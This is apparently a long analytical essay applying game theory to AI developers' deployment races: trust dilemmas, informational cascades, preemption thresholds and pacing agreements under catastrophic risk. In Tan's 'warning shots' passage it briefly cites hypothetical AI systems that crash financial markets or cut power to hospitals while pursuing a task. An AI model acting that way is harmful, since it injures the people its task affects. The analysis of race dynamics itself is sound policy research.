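### A small doubt about the rival's estimate

Now suppose the developers are competitors again, with the payoffs from the illustration. When π is between 0.5 and 0.786, they are in a trust dilemma, and the payoffs alone don't determine whether they hold or deploy. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that a little private uncertainty can determine it. In a global game, each player sees a slightly inaccurate measure of the payoffs and must take into account that the other player has seen a slightly different one.

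Suppose each developer's estimate of π has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A developer whose estimate is above 0.786 will deploy whatever it expects its rival to do. If a developer's estimate is 0.78, there is roughly a one in three chance that its rival's estimate is above 0.786, in which case the rival will deploy. At 0.78, deploying is better than holding by 0.56 if the rival deploys, and worse by only 0.08 if the rival holds. The developer should therefore deploy, even if it believes that a rival with an estimate below 0.786 would hold.

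The rival can work this out too. Once both know that anyone above about 0.775 will deploy, a developer at 0.77 has a similar reason to deploy, and the cutoff falls again, to 0.768, then 0.763, then 0.760. Similar reasoning raises the lower cutoff from 0.5, below which a developer holds whatever its rival does. The two cutoffs meet at 0.75. A developer with that estimate thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower, and deploying is better by 0.5 if the rival deploys and worse by 0.5 if it holds.

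Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of this research, show that players can reach the same answer without going through all these steps. They only have to treat the rival's choice as the toss of a coin. In the illustration, the average advantage of deploying over holding is then

½(2π − 1) + ½(14π − 11) = 8π − 6

which is positive when π is above 0.75. Starting from a 10% chance of danger, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of 3 to bring π down to that point.

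This is good news for most of the trust dilemma. The original flag has a ratio of 4 and leaves π at 0.69, so both developers hold back. If they had known they shared exactly the same estimate, they could also have both deployed.

When π is just above the cutoff, between 0.75 and 0.786, two developers with identical estimates could both hold back, but two with slightly different estimates both deploy. When both deploy at π = 0.76, each expects to lose 1.88. The prisoner's dilemma begins at 0.786, so from 0.75 to 0.917 both developers deploy although both would prefer that both hold.

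The cutoff depends on the payoffs. If releasing reduced a developer's payoff by 0.25 instead of 1, the cutoff would fall to about 0.66, and both developers would deploy after the flag. They would also both deploy if each bore only 3 of the 10 in losses, which would lower the cutoff to about 0.56.

The theory makes some strong assumptions. The developers must choose at the same time, and each must know how accurate the other's estimate is. Each must also see some chance that π is high enough or low enough for one choice to be best whatever the rival does, because the chain of reasoning starts from those cases. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites laboratory experiments as strong support for the theory's predictions. But the coin-toss rule is less certain to hold when players have different payoffs or more than two options. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in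 Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, find that there is still a single outcome as the errors become very small, but that it may depend on how the errors are distributed.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the developers' private evidence is much more precise than the public information they share. In Morris and Shin's main example, each of two investors does better if the other also invests, and there are two equilibria whenever a number describing economic conditions is between 0 and 1. If public information measures that number with an error of 0.1, their formula guarantees a single equilibrium only when the private errors are below about 0.035. If the public error is 0.01, the private errors must be below about 0.0004. A detailed public account of an AI incident could therefore bring back both equilibria, and the outcome would again depend on what the developers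 expect of each other.

### Knowing that the other knows

A public account has this effect because each developer that reads it knows that its rival can read it too. Two developers can each know about a danger without knowing that the other does. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much this can matter, using a game in which two players need to coordinate but only one of them learns which situation they are in.

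To apply his argument to the illustration, suppose Developer A sometimes discovers a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which brings π down to 0.783. That is just inside the trust dilemma, where a developer should hold only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will hold. If there is no warning, π is at least 0.90 and both deploy. When A finds a warning, its computer automatically notifies B. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. So when A finds a warning, both developers know about it in 99 cases out of 100.

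If B has received no message, there was probably no warning, so B deploys. In the version of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, there is initially a 51% chance that there is nothing to report, and 1% of messages are lost. A player who receives no message can therefore be 99% sure that there was nothing to report.

Next, suppose that A has sent its notice but received no confirmation. Either the notice got lost or B's confirmation did. A lost notice is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could get lost only if the notice had arrived. If the notice got lost, B deploys. A is therefore slightly less than 50% sure that B will hold. It needs to be 93% sure, so it deploys.

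B can follow this reasoning. If B has received the notice and sent a confirmation but heard nothing more, it is slightly more likely than not that A never got the confirmation, in which case A will deploy. So B deploys too. The argument repeats for every further message. Even after a hundred confirmations, the developer waiting for the next one deploys, and so does its rival.

This happens only with fairly weak warnings. After the original flag, holding is worthwhile for a developer that is at least 23% sure its rival will hold, so a chance of almost 50% is enough for holding to remain an equilibrium. The dividing line is again a likelihood ratio of about 3 because, as Morris and Shin explain, private estimates create the same kind of doubt as lost messages. That doubt threatens equilibria that would fail the coin-toss rule.

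Confirming receipt can make things worse, because each reply creates a new doubt about whether it arrived. If A sent a single notice and B had no way to reply, A could be 99% sure that B had received it and would hold. B, on receiving the notice, could be certain that A would hold, so both could hold in 99 cases out of 100.

Company executives are unlikely to reason through a hundred layers of confirmation, and one or two would probably satisfy them. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists beyond Rubinstein's unusual setup, both with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together. AI companies that discuss a danger in separate small groups might therefore find it harder to hold back together than if they all met at once.

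### What a rival's release reveals

A developer that can't see a rival's test results can still see what the rival releases. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts with a 51% belief that A is better, and each person also has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person infers from that choice that the first tip favoured A. That tip cancels her own, so she goes by the original 51% and chooses A. Her choice gives the third person no new information, so the third also chooses A, as does everyone after.

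*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade. It begins when people do best to follow those before them, regardless of their own information. In the paper's basic model, the option is equally likely to be good or bad. If private signals are right 80% of the time, like the test in the running example, a long line of people has about a 14% chance of settling on the wrong choice. If people could see one another's signals as well as their actions, they would eventually have enough contrary evidence to correct the mistake.

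Suppose a developer with a flagged system sees a rival release a similar one. If the rival released it because an independent test of the same quality came back clean, that result offsets the developer's own flag, and the probability of danger falls from 31% back to 10%. If competitive pressure would have led the rival to release it regardless of the test result, the release provides no information about the danger, and the probability stays at 31%.

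In the two-developer game, this inference affects how worried the developer should be but doesn't change its choice, because once the rival has released, the developer already has reason to follow at π = 0.69. With three developers, the inference does change the third's choice. The third gains from joining two rivals only if π exceeds 0.75, so it holds back at a 31% chance of danger and deploys at 10%.

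The truth may lie somewhere between a clean test and pure competitive pressure. Suppose the first rival certainly releases after a clean test and might also release after a flag, while the second only followed the first and so adds no evidence of its own. The third developer, which has a flag, should then estimate the danger as follows:

| Chance that the first rival would release despite a flag | Probability of danger |
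|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 31% |

The third developer should follow only if it thinks this chance is below about 62%. If it counts the second release as another clean test, it will estimate the danger at about 3% and be much too confident.

The unilateralist's curse weakens the evidence further. Suppose four rivals have independently tested similar systems, and each would release only after a clean test. A developer whose own test flagged danger hears only that at least one of them has released. Even if the danger is real, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four tests comes back clean. The news therefore reduces the probability of danger from 31% to only 21%, compared with 10% when there was one rival. The developer would learn more by finding out what the other three had decided, and why.

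To interpret a rival's release, a developer needs to know whether the rival tested for this danger and whether that test was independent of the developer's own. It also needs to know how similar the two systems are, because the rival's model may have passed because of safeguards that the developer's model lacks.

It is hardest to find out what the rival would have done after a flag. A rival that bears only 3 of the 10 in losses would release after a flag even with no competitor, so its release gives no information about its test. If a company has held back flagged systems before, its releases are more informative. Release criteria published in advance can also help, if the company follows them. Timing may help too, since a launch brought forward just after a competitor's is more likely to be a response to pressure. Managers can also have personal reasons to imitate. Banerjee, like Bikhchandani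 and colleagues, refers to earlier work in which managers copy one another to protect their reputations.

In Banerjee's model, people choose in a fixed order and can't wait, whereas a developer can often delay while it looks for better evidence. Cascades are also fragile. People in one know that it rests on very little information, so a modest amount of new public evidence can reverse it. For AI systems, that could mean a run of withdrawals. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues review three decades of this research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024) and conclude that watching others can pool information efficiently, lead to mistakes or stop people from learning altogether.

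Banerjee finds that a group may do better if its first few members have to choose without seeing what others chose, since their choices then reveal what they know. Developers could similarly have their safety staff record a judgement of the danger before learning what rivals have released. That would at least preserve the company's own assessment, even if it later followed the others.

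## Deploying first because a rival might

A developer may launch early because waiting to see what its rival releases would let the rival go first, and the rival may do the same. Economists call this preemption. They developed the basic theory for ordinary technologies, where firms risked only profits.

### How fear of coming second uses up the value of waiting

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. Suppose, for illustration, that being first to launch a product is worth 1 after one month of work, rising steadily to 6 after six months, and that coming second is always worth 2. A firm with no rival would wait the full six months. But if its rival plans to launch then, the firm does better by launching slightly earlier, which gets it nearly 6 instead of 2. The rival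 can work this out and plan to launch earlier still. The planned date keeps getting earlier until month two, when going first is worth no more than coming second. Each firm then gets 2 and loses the benefit of waiting.

*Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on the timing of investments, describes the general result that competition to go first uses up the first mover's advantage, so both firms can expect only the follower's payoff. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can wait and adopt late if going first gains them little enough. In the example, this could happen if the market had room for both products, so that each firm did at least as well by launching together in month six as by launching alone any earlier.

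These results are for two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole's finding of equal payoffs does not generally extend to larger groups, and *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) also shows that intuitions from the two-player game can fail with more players.

### Two thresholds for releasing a dangerous system

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, added a shared catastrophe to this kind of race, and in May 2026 revised the paper as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His players are two countries competing to deploy AGI, but the formulas can also describe companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The prize V, the loss D, the release cost I and the chance of safety π mean the same as before, and S is the follower's share of the prize. Their payoffs are:

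Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader pays for the release and normally gets most of the prize, but the leader and its rival both suffer any catastrophe. Tan sets S close to zero because he expects the first AGI to let its owner dominate every field.

Leading is better than following when the prize is above the preemption threshold:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Leading is better than getting nothing when the prize is above the survival threshold:

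(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If S is zero, this second condition is the one a developer with no rival would use.

For the flagged system in the running example, π is 0.69, D is 10 and I is 1. With S at zero, the preemption threshold is 1.44 and the survival threshold is 5.89. The prize of 4 lies between them, in what Tan calls the "suicide region". Leading is worth −1.31 and following is worth −3.08, so a developer that has to lead or follow will deploy, even though it expects a loss.

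He also calculates when a planner who cared equally about both players would deploy. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player, which raises the threshold for the flagged system to 10.33. Even a developer that waited for the survival threshold would therefore deploy too early for the two players' combined interests. The planner's calculation still leaves out everyone else.

The pressure to go first depends heavily on S, the follower's share of the prize. If S were about 32%, the preemption threshold would rise to 4 and the developer would have no reason to hurry. But in Tan's formula the follower gets its share without paying for a release. If it also had to pay 1, leading would be better whenever S was below half.

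### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

As in the two-developer game when a rival was certain to deploy, the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, cancels out when a player compares its options. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. For the flagged system, with the prize still at 4, changing D has these effects:

| D | Value of leading | Value of following | Advantage of leading | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
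|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.92 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 2.78 |
| 10 | −1.31 | −3.08 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 5.89 |
| 20 | −4.38 | −6.15 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 10.33 |
| 100 | −29.00 | −30.77 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 45.89 |

A worse catastrophe makes both options worse by the same amount, so the preemption threshold doesn't change. The survival threshold rises, which widens the zone between them. Developers then expect to lose from more of the deployments that competition produces, although they are no more likely to deploy.

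Proposition 3 of the revised paper has a sign error. It defines the zone's width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as D rises. The width should be the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, and with that correction Tan's conclusion holds.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the destruction a war would cause. His formula for that prize is the same as the survival threshold with S at zero. But a country that holds its fire expects to survive, because the threat of retaliation restrains the other side too. He argues that nothing comparable restrains the rival in the AI race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument for general readers, concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone. That conclusion depends on what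 the rival is assumed to do, as well as on the technology.

Tan also concludes that smaller AI disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race by themselves. His examples include a trading agent that sets off a financial crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such an event might convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. That would raise D, but it would not change the preemption threshold. He makes an exception for a disaster that leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability or making the winner share the prize.

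This argument works for warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be. But a warning that a catastrophe is more likely also lowers π, which does not cancel completely because a catastrophe destroys the leader's prize. One flag raises the preemption threshold from 1.11 to 1.44, and a second raises it to 2.78. The threshold reaches 4 when π falls to 0.25, which takes a likelihood ratio of 27. A strong enough warning would therefore stop the race even in Tan's model, but it would have to be three times as strong as the one that made both developers hold back in the earlier game.

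### The developer that thinks itself safer

So far both players have had the same chance of deploying safely. Tan then considers a player that believes its own chance is higher than its rival's. The advantage of leading becomes, with S at zero,

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own flagged system has a 69% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 59% chance. The premium is 10 × 0.10 = 1, which covers the whole cost of release. The preemption threshold falls to zero, so the developer would deploy a system with no commercial value to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous.

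The size of the catastrophe matters again, but a larger one now pushes the developer towards deploying. If D were 20, a safety advantage of five percentage points would have the same effect. Tan therefore expects a warning shot to speed up a race between players who each believe they are the safer one. He finds this belief in the public arguments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have made for taking part.

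Developers can't all be safer than their rivals. A developer usually knows its own safeguards in detail but sees its rival's only from outside, so it may conclude that the rival takes few precautions simply because it doesn't know about them. Tan treats the premium as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but a vote is a less promising remedy here because a developer that is sure it is safer than its rivals would see little reason to accept the result.

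The formula can also give a developer more reason for restraint than Tan's discussion suggests. If the flag concerns a fault in the developer's own system, and the rival's system still has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer loses 1 on average if the rival releases and 1.31 if it deploys first. It should therefore hold back even if the rival is certain to release. The same is true if a rival with a similar system would release only after the system passed an independent test, because that result would offset the flag.

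### When the rival might hold

The comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. Suppose that if the developer holds, its rival will deploy a system with the same danger with probability q, and will otherwise hold too. Deploying now is still worth −1.31. Holding is worth −3.08q, because the developer is exposed to a catastrophe only if the rival deploys. Deploying is better when

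q > 1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D)

For the flagged system, the threshold is 1 − 1.77/3.08, or 0.425. A developer should deploy if it puts the chance of its rival stepping in above 42.5%, and hold if it puts it lower.

The loss D is back in the formula. It cancels only when q is 1, since the rival would then cause the same danger anyway. At any lower q, deploying exposes the developer to a catastrophe that might not otherwise have happened, and the worse the catastrophe, the surer it has to be about its rival:

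| D | Deploy after one flag if q is above | Deploy after two flags if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (deploys regardless) | 77% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 93% |
| 20 | 71% | 97% |
| 100 | 94% | 99% |

If a catastrophe is 25 times as bad as the prize is good, as in the last row, even a 90% chance that the rival will deploy does not justify deploying first after a flag. Tan's claim that the size of the disaster has no effect therefore applies only if the rival is certain, or almost certain, to deploy.

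The rival faces the same calculation, so the two are again in a trust dilemma, but less suspicion is enough to start a race. In the earlier game, where the two chose at the same time, a developer with a flagged system deployed only if it thought its rival was at least 77% likely to deploy. The cutoff is lower here because a developer that goes first takes the whole prize and the rival gives up. If the rival would launch anyway and split the market, the cutoff returns to 77%. A split market may be closer to how AI companies compete now, since one company's launch seldom stops another from releasing its own model.

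Holding is also more attractive if the developer can use the time to run the second test described earlier, which was worth 0.98 without a rival. Suppose the rival will either step in during the test or not at all. Waiting is then worth

0.98(1 − q) − 3.08q

This falls to zero when q is about 0.24, so a moderate fear of the rival eliminates the value of waiting. Waiting still beats deploying at once until q reaches 0.56. But if the rival is certain to release sooner or later, the test is worth nothing. Even after a second flag, deploying (−5.96) would be slightly better than letting the rival deploy (−6.40), so no result could change the developer's decision.

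The cutoff can also be much lower if coming second is a disaster in itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. If a safe win by the rival were worth −4 to the developer in the example, instead of 0, the developer would deploy whenever q was above 0.22. A government is more likely than a company to see coming second this way.

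### Whether the race has already begun

In the revised paper, Tan responds to the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which mutual restraint is stable if the shared loss is large enough. He argues that their model describes the period before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. He starts his model with the race under way, and treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

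This accurately describes how his model differs from RAND's basic game, but it doesn't show that the assumption is right. A rival that has joined a race to build a system can still decide whether to release it. Abraham and colleagues also have a version in which countries choose their pace repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Mutual restraint can survive in that version if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, steady progress brings enough benefit, and each country expects that if it speeds up, the other will race from then on. The RAND models and Tan's imply largely the same response to a rival that is sure to race, but they differ on whether to assume that it will. In a later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that accumulating catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

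Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning supports Tan's assumption better than his own reply does. If the prize keeps growing while the danger stays at 31%, deploying becomes profitable even for a developer with no rival once the prize passes 5.89. Both developers know that one of them will eventually deploy, so each has a reason to do it slightly before the other. Deployment therefore moves earlier, to the point where the prize is worth only 1.44 and both developers expect to lose 3.08, which is the follower's payoff. This happens even if neither is reckless, as long as both are sure that waiting will end with someone deploying a system that is no safer than it is today.

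New evidence can break this chain. Suppose that a second test is coming, that its result will apply to both systems, and that both developers would abandon their systems if it raised another flag. If the test comes back clean, which happens in 62% of cases, the danger falls to 10%. Even a developer that was sure to lose the race after a clean result would lose only 1 in those cases. Waiting is therefore worth at least −0.62, compared with −1.31 for deploying now. Neither developer has reason to deploy before the result, provided that each believes the other will wait for it and act on it.

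Tan's formulas can't capture this because they compare payoffs at a single moment. Safety improves with research time in his model, but he leaves it to future work to value the option to wait. He shows that a developer may rationally release a dangerous system when it expects its rival to do the same regardless of the evidence, but not that developers in a race must expect this of each other.

### How likely a rival is to step in

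To estimate q, a developer needs to know whether its rival could release a similar system in time, and whether it would. Dario Amodei has remarked that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which bears on whether the rival could. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be ready at any point in the next twelve weeks. The chance that it will be ready before testing ends is then 17% for a two-week test and 50% for a six-week test. If there is only a 60% chance that it would release the system despite the danger, the chance that it releases first is 10% with the shorter test and 30% with the longer one.

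A lead of a few months may therefore be enough for a short test. It matters much less if the developer is considering abandoning the system permanently, because the rival will probably catch up, leaving only the rival's willingness to release as a factor. In this example, q would then be 60%, which is above the cutoff.

The best evidence of closeness would compare the companies' unreleased systems on the ability that caused the warning. Public test scores and launch dates are easier to get, but they show how close the companies were when they finished their previous models. They may also be a poor guide to a particular danger, since two models with similar overall scores can differ in how well they find security flaws. The information also goes out of date. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) allows for this by letting each competitor's private information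 change over time, as it would while competing researchers improve their inventions.

A rival's willingness to release is harder to observe. Its past conduct and published release criteria can help predict a release as well as interpret one. A developer should also ask how it arrived at its own estimate of q. A high q justifies a release that would bring in revenue, so the people who want to launch have a motive to believe a rival is about to.

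Tan accepts that information about the rival can change the outcome. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will not be able to deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to return to the survival threshold and put safety first. But near the end of a race, he thinks a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Better information about who is close would therefore help a developer with a comfortable lead to wait, but could make a race between two nearly equal developers worse.

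## Slowing down, and speeding up again

A developer releases a given system once, but it continually decides how fast to work on the next one. It can slow down after a warning, watch its rival, and speed up again if the rival hasn't slowed down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this choice. It opens with Dario Amodei's call that month for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

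### Racing and pacing

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for half a unit of time adds half a unit of capability. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g whatever the firms do.

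There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, both face a hazard rate, λ, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can rise with the distance above the threshold, but the examples here keep it constant.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

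e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. One of the paper's own examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate, r, of 3. An extra 0.1 of capability then raises a firm's own profit by 22% and lowers its rival's by 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position relative to the threshold and the other firm. If the two firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to close the gap and the leader slows down to let it, unless the leader would do better by continuing to race.

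### Why both strategies can last

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5 and the firms face no hazard. At a discount rate of 3, this is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit. If they race forever, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard λ acts as extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(2 + λ) times the current rate of profit.

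| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

The paper's first theorem gives the boundaries between these regimes. Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, always racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, which is 1 here, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. At and between these cutoffs, both are equilibria.

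The cutoffs differ because a firm gives up more profit growth when it slows down alone. When both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up 0.5 of profit growth, since its rival's slower progress partly makes up for its own. When a leader slows by itself, its rival keeps reducing its profit, and it gives up 1. At a hazard of 0.9, slowing down is therefore worthwhile if both firms do it, but not if the leader does it alone.

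The paper gives an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If the leader paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. What the leader gains from this depends on what the rival does next:

| Leader's choice | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Race throughout | 0.345 |
| Slow down, after which the rival paces too | 0.370 |
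| Slow down, after which the rival keeps racing | 0.340 |

This is a mild trust dilemma. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace once they are level.

A larger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than 0.29 ahead would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace after catching up, because the wait would be too long. At a hazard of 0.6, a lead of 0.044 is enough to make it race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader could pause and still win, but here the leader has to give up its whole lead before its rival slows down too.

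### What a warning changes

Suppose a warning raises both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.9. Before the warning, no threat of retaliation can sustain permanent pacing, because either firm can guarantee itself 0.417 by racing. After the warning, pacing is worth more to both firms than racing, and a threat can sustain it. Each firm paces until either one races, and then both race forever. The threat is believable because, at a hazard of 0.9, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races.

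For the same reason, the warning does not make the firms start pacing. If both were racing when it arrived and each expects the other to continue, both will. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't even make itself safer by slowing down, because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead.

A warning can also come too late for a pause to be worthwhile. Capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other and more than 0.062 above the threshold would both do better to keep racing than to pause for the 0.12 units of time that safety would need to catch up.

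The firms in this model know the hazard, and each knows that the other knows it. They also know exactly where the threshold is, which made a large difference in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments. The model therefore represents an uncertain warning only as a change in λ. This is a significant simplification, because an uncertain hazard deters firms less than a known hazard equal to its average.

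To see why, extend the model so that the danger is either real, with some constant hazard, or absent. If the alarm is false, a firm that races forever gets 0.5. The table uses the flags from the running example and shows how large the hazard would have to be, if real, for racing to be worth no more than pacing:

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | Hazard needed, if real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No hazard is high enough |
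| One flag | 31% | 3.7 |
| Two flags | 64% | 0.91 |
| Certainty | 100% | 0.5 |

After one flag, the average hazard has to be about 1.1 for pacing to be worth more than racing, which is more than twice the cutoff for a known hazard. If the danger is real, it can at most wipe out the value of racing, however severe it is. If it isn't real, the firm that raced keeps that full value. Racing is therefore worth more than pacing whenever the chance that the danger is real is below 20%.

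This comparison assumes that the firms learn nothing further and would stay slow forever after a false alarm. If a test could settle the question, they could slow down while it ran and speed up again after a clean result, and they would lose much less than if they stayed slow forever. Fudenberg and Koh point out that here too, restraint would be easier if firms counted some of society's losses as their own.

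### When progress is hidden

In an extended version of the model, a firm can promise to pace but secretly race, because its rival sees its progress only when it is deployed, after a fixed lag L. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for L units of time before its rival notices and starts racing too. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps.

With a constant hazard and the same numbers as before, the value of cheating has two parts. Until the rival reacts, the cheat's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, because its rival is moving at only half speed. The combined effect of discounting, growth and hazard is then 3 − 1.5 + λ, or 1.5 + λ. After the rival reacts, it is 2 + λ, as in an ordinary race. Cheating is therefore worth

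B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)) / (1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) / (2 + λ)

Pacing survives as long as this is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)

so the longest lag that pacing can survive is

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.6, the expression in square brackets is 0.8 × 0.4 × 2.6 = 0.832. Its logarithm is −0.184, and dividing 0.184 by 2.1 gives a lag of 0.088. At a hazard of 0.9, the expression is 0.8 × 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.232. Its logarithm is −1.461, and dividing 1.461 by 2.4 gives a lag of 0.609. Putting each lag into the formula for B(L) gives 0.4.

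| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A stronger warning thus makes slowing down more attractive and easier to sustain when firms can race in secret. Just above the lower cutoff, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a small undetected lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. When the hazard reaches 1, a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival would never find out.

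These lags are hard to translate into months, so the direction of the result is more useful than the figures. If a unit of time were three years, the lags would be about 3 months at a hazard of 0.6 and 22 months at 0.9. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that firms valued a profit one year away at only 37% of the same profit today. If firms discounted at a more ordinary 10% a year, a unit would be 30 years and the lags would be about 2.6 and 18 years. Racing against a stationary rival would then raise a firm's profit by only 7% a year, which seems far too slow for AI.

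Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. A shorter lag makes pacing possible at lower hazards, but it does not rule out racing. In this version of the model, racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every lag and hazard when the firms are level, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

In this version, hidden models also earn nothing and endanger nobody until the firm deploys them. Real developers can use an unreleased model to speed up their own research, which would make secret progress more valuable. It would also be more dangerous, since unreleased models can do damage. A real company can keep a model secret for longer, whereas these firms have to deploy on schedule.

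### When a firm that stops cannot start again

An agreement to stop for good can't be reversed, but *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, gives reasons to doubt that this makes it stronger than an agreement to slow down. In their model, both firms race until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped, and they keep earning profits from the technology they already have.

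With the same profit formula, α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard, each firm gives up 1 of profit growth if both stop, but a firm whose rival has already stopped gives up 2 by stopping as well. A hazard between 1 and 2 therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would prefer a joint stop to a race but each would carry on if the other stopped. In the pacing model, a hazard in the middle range allowed cooperation because each firm knew that its rival could speed up again after slowing down, a threat that a firm cannot make once it has stopped forever.

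Above 2, a firm prefers to stop once its rival has. If each can see immediately what the other does, both stop at once. Where the hazard grows with capability, the firms stop later, at a point between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything, and the upper is where it would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. For one set of the paper's parameters, in a market that firms share according to their relative capability, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of capability. Competition can therefore lead firms to develop the technology well past the point where a single firm would have stopped, even with perfect information.

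If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stopped first loses ground while its rival keeps going, and the danger continues. With a constant hazard, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain, when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With r still at 3, that is 0.25 units of time at a hazard of 2.5, and 0.5 at a hazard of 4. As in the pacing model, greater danger makes a longer delay tolerable. But here a delay below the threshold guarantees that the firms eventually stop, whereas in the pacing model it only makes restraint possible. Once one firm has stopped permanently, its rival does best to stop too if the hazard is above 2. Each firm would still rather stop second, because the second ends up slightly ahead, so both may wait for a while. The sooner a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the less it gains from waiting,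 and the sooner both stop.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a type that will never stop. In their example, two firms that stop together each get 10, and two that race forever get about 1.2. If news takes two units of time on average, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster |
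| 8.7% to 17.4% | Both stop on an agreed date, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by stopping first |

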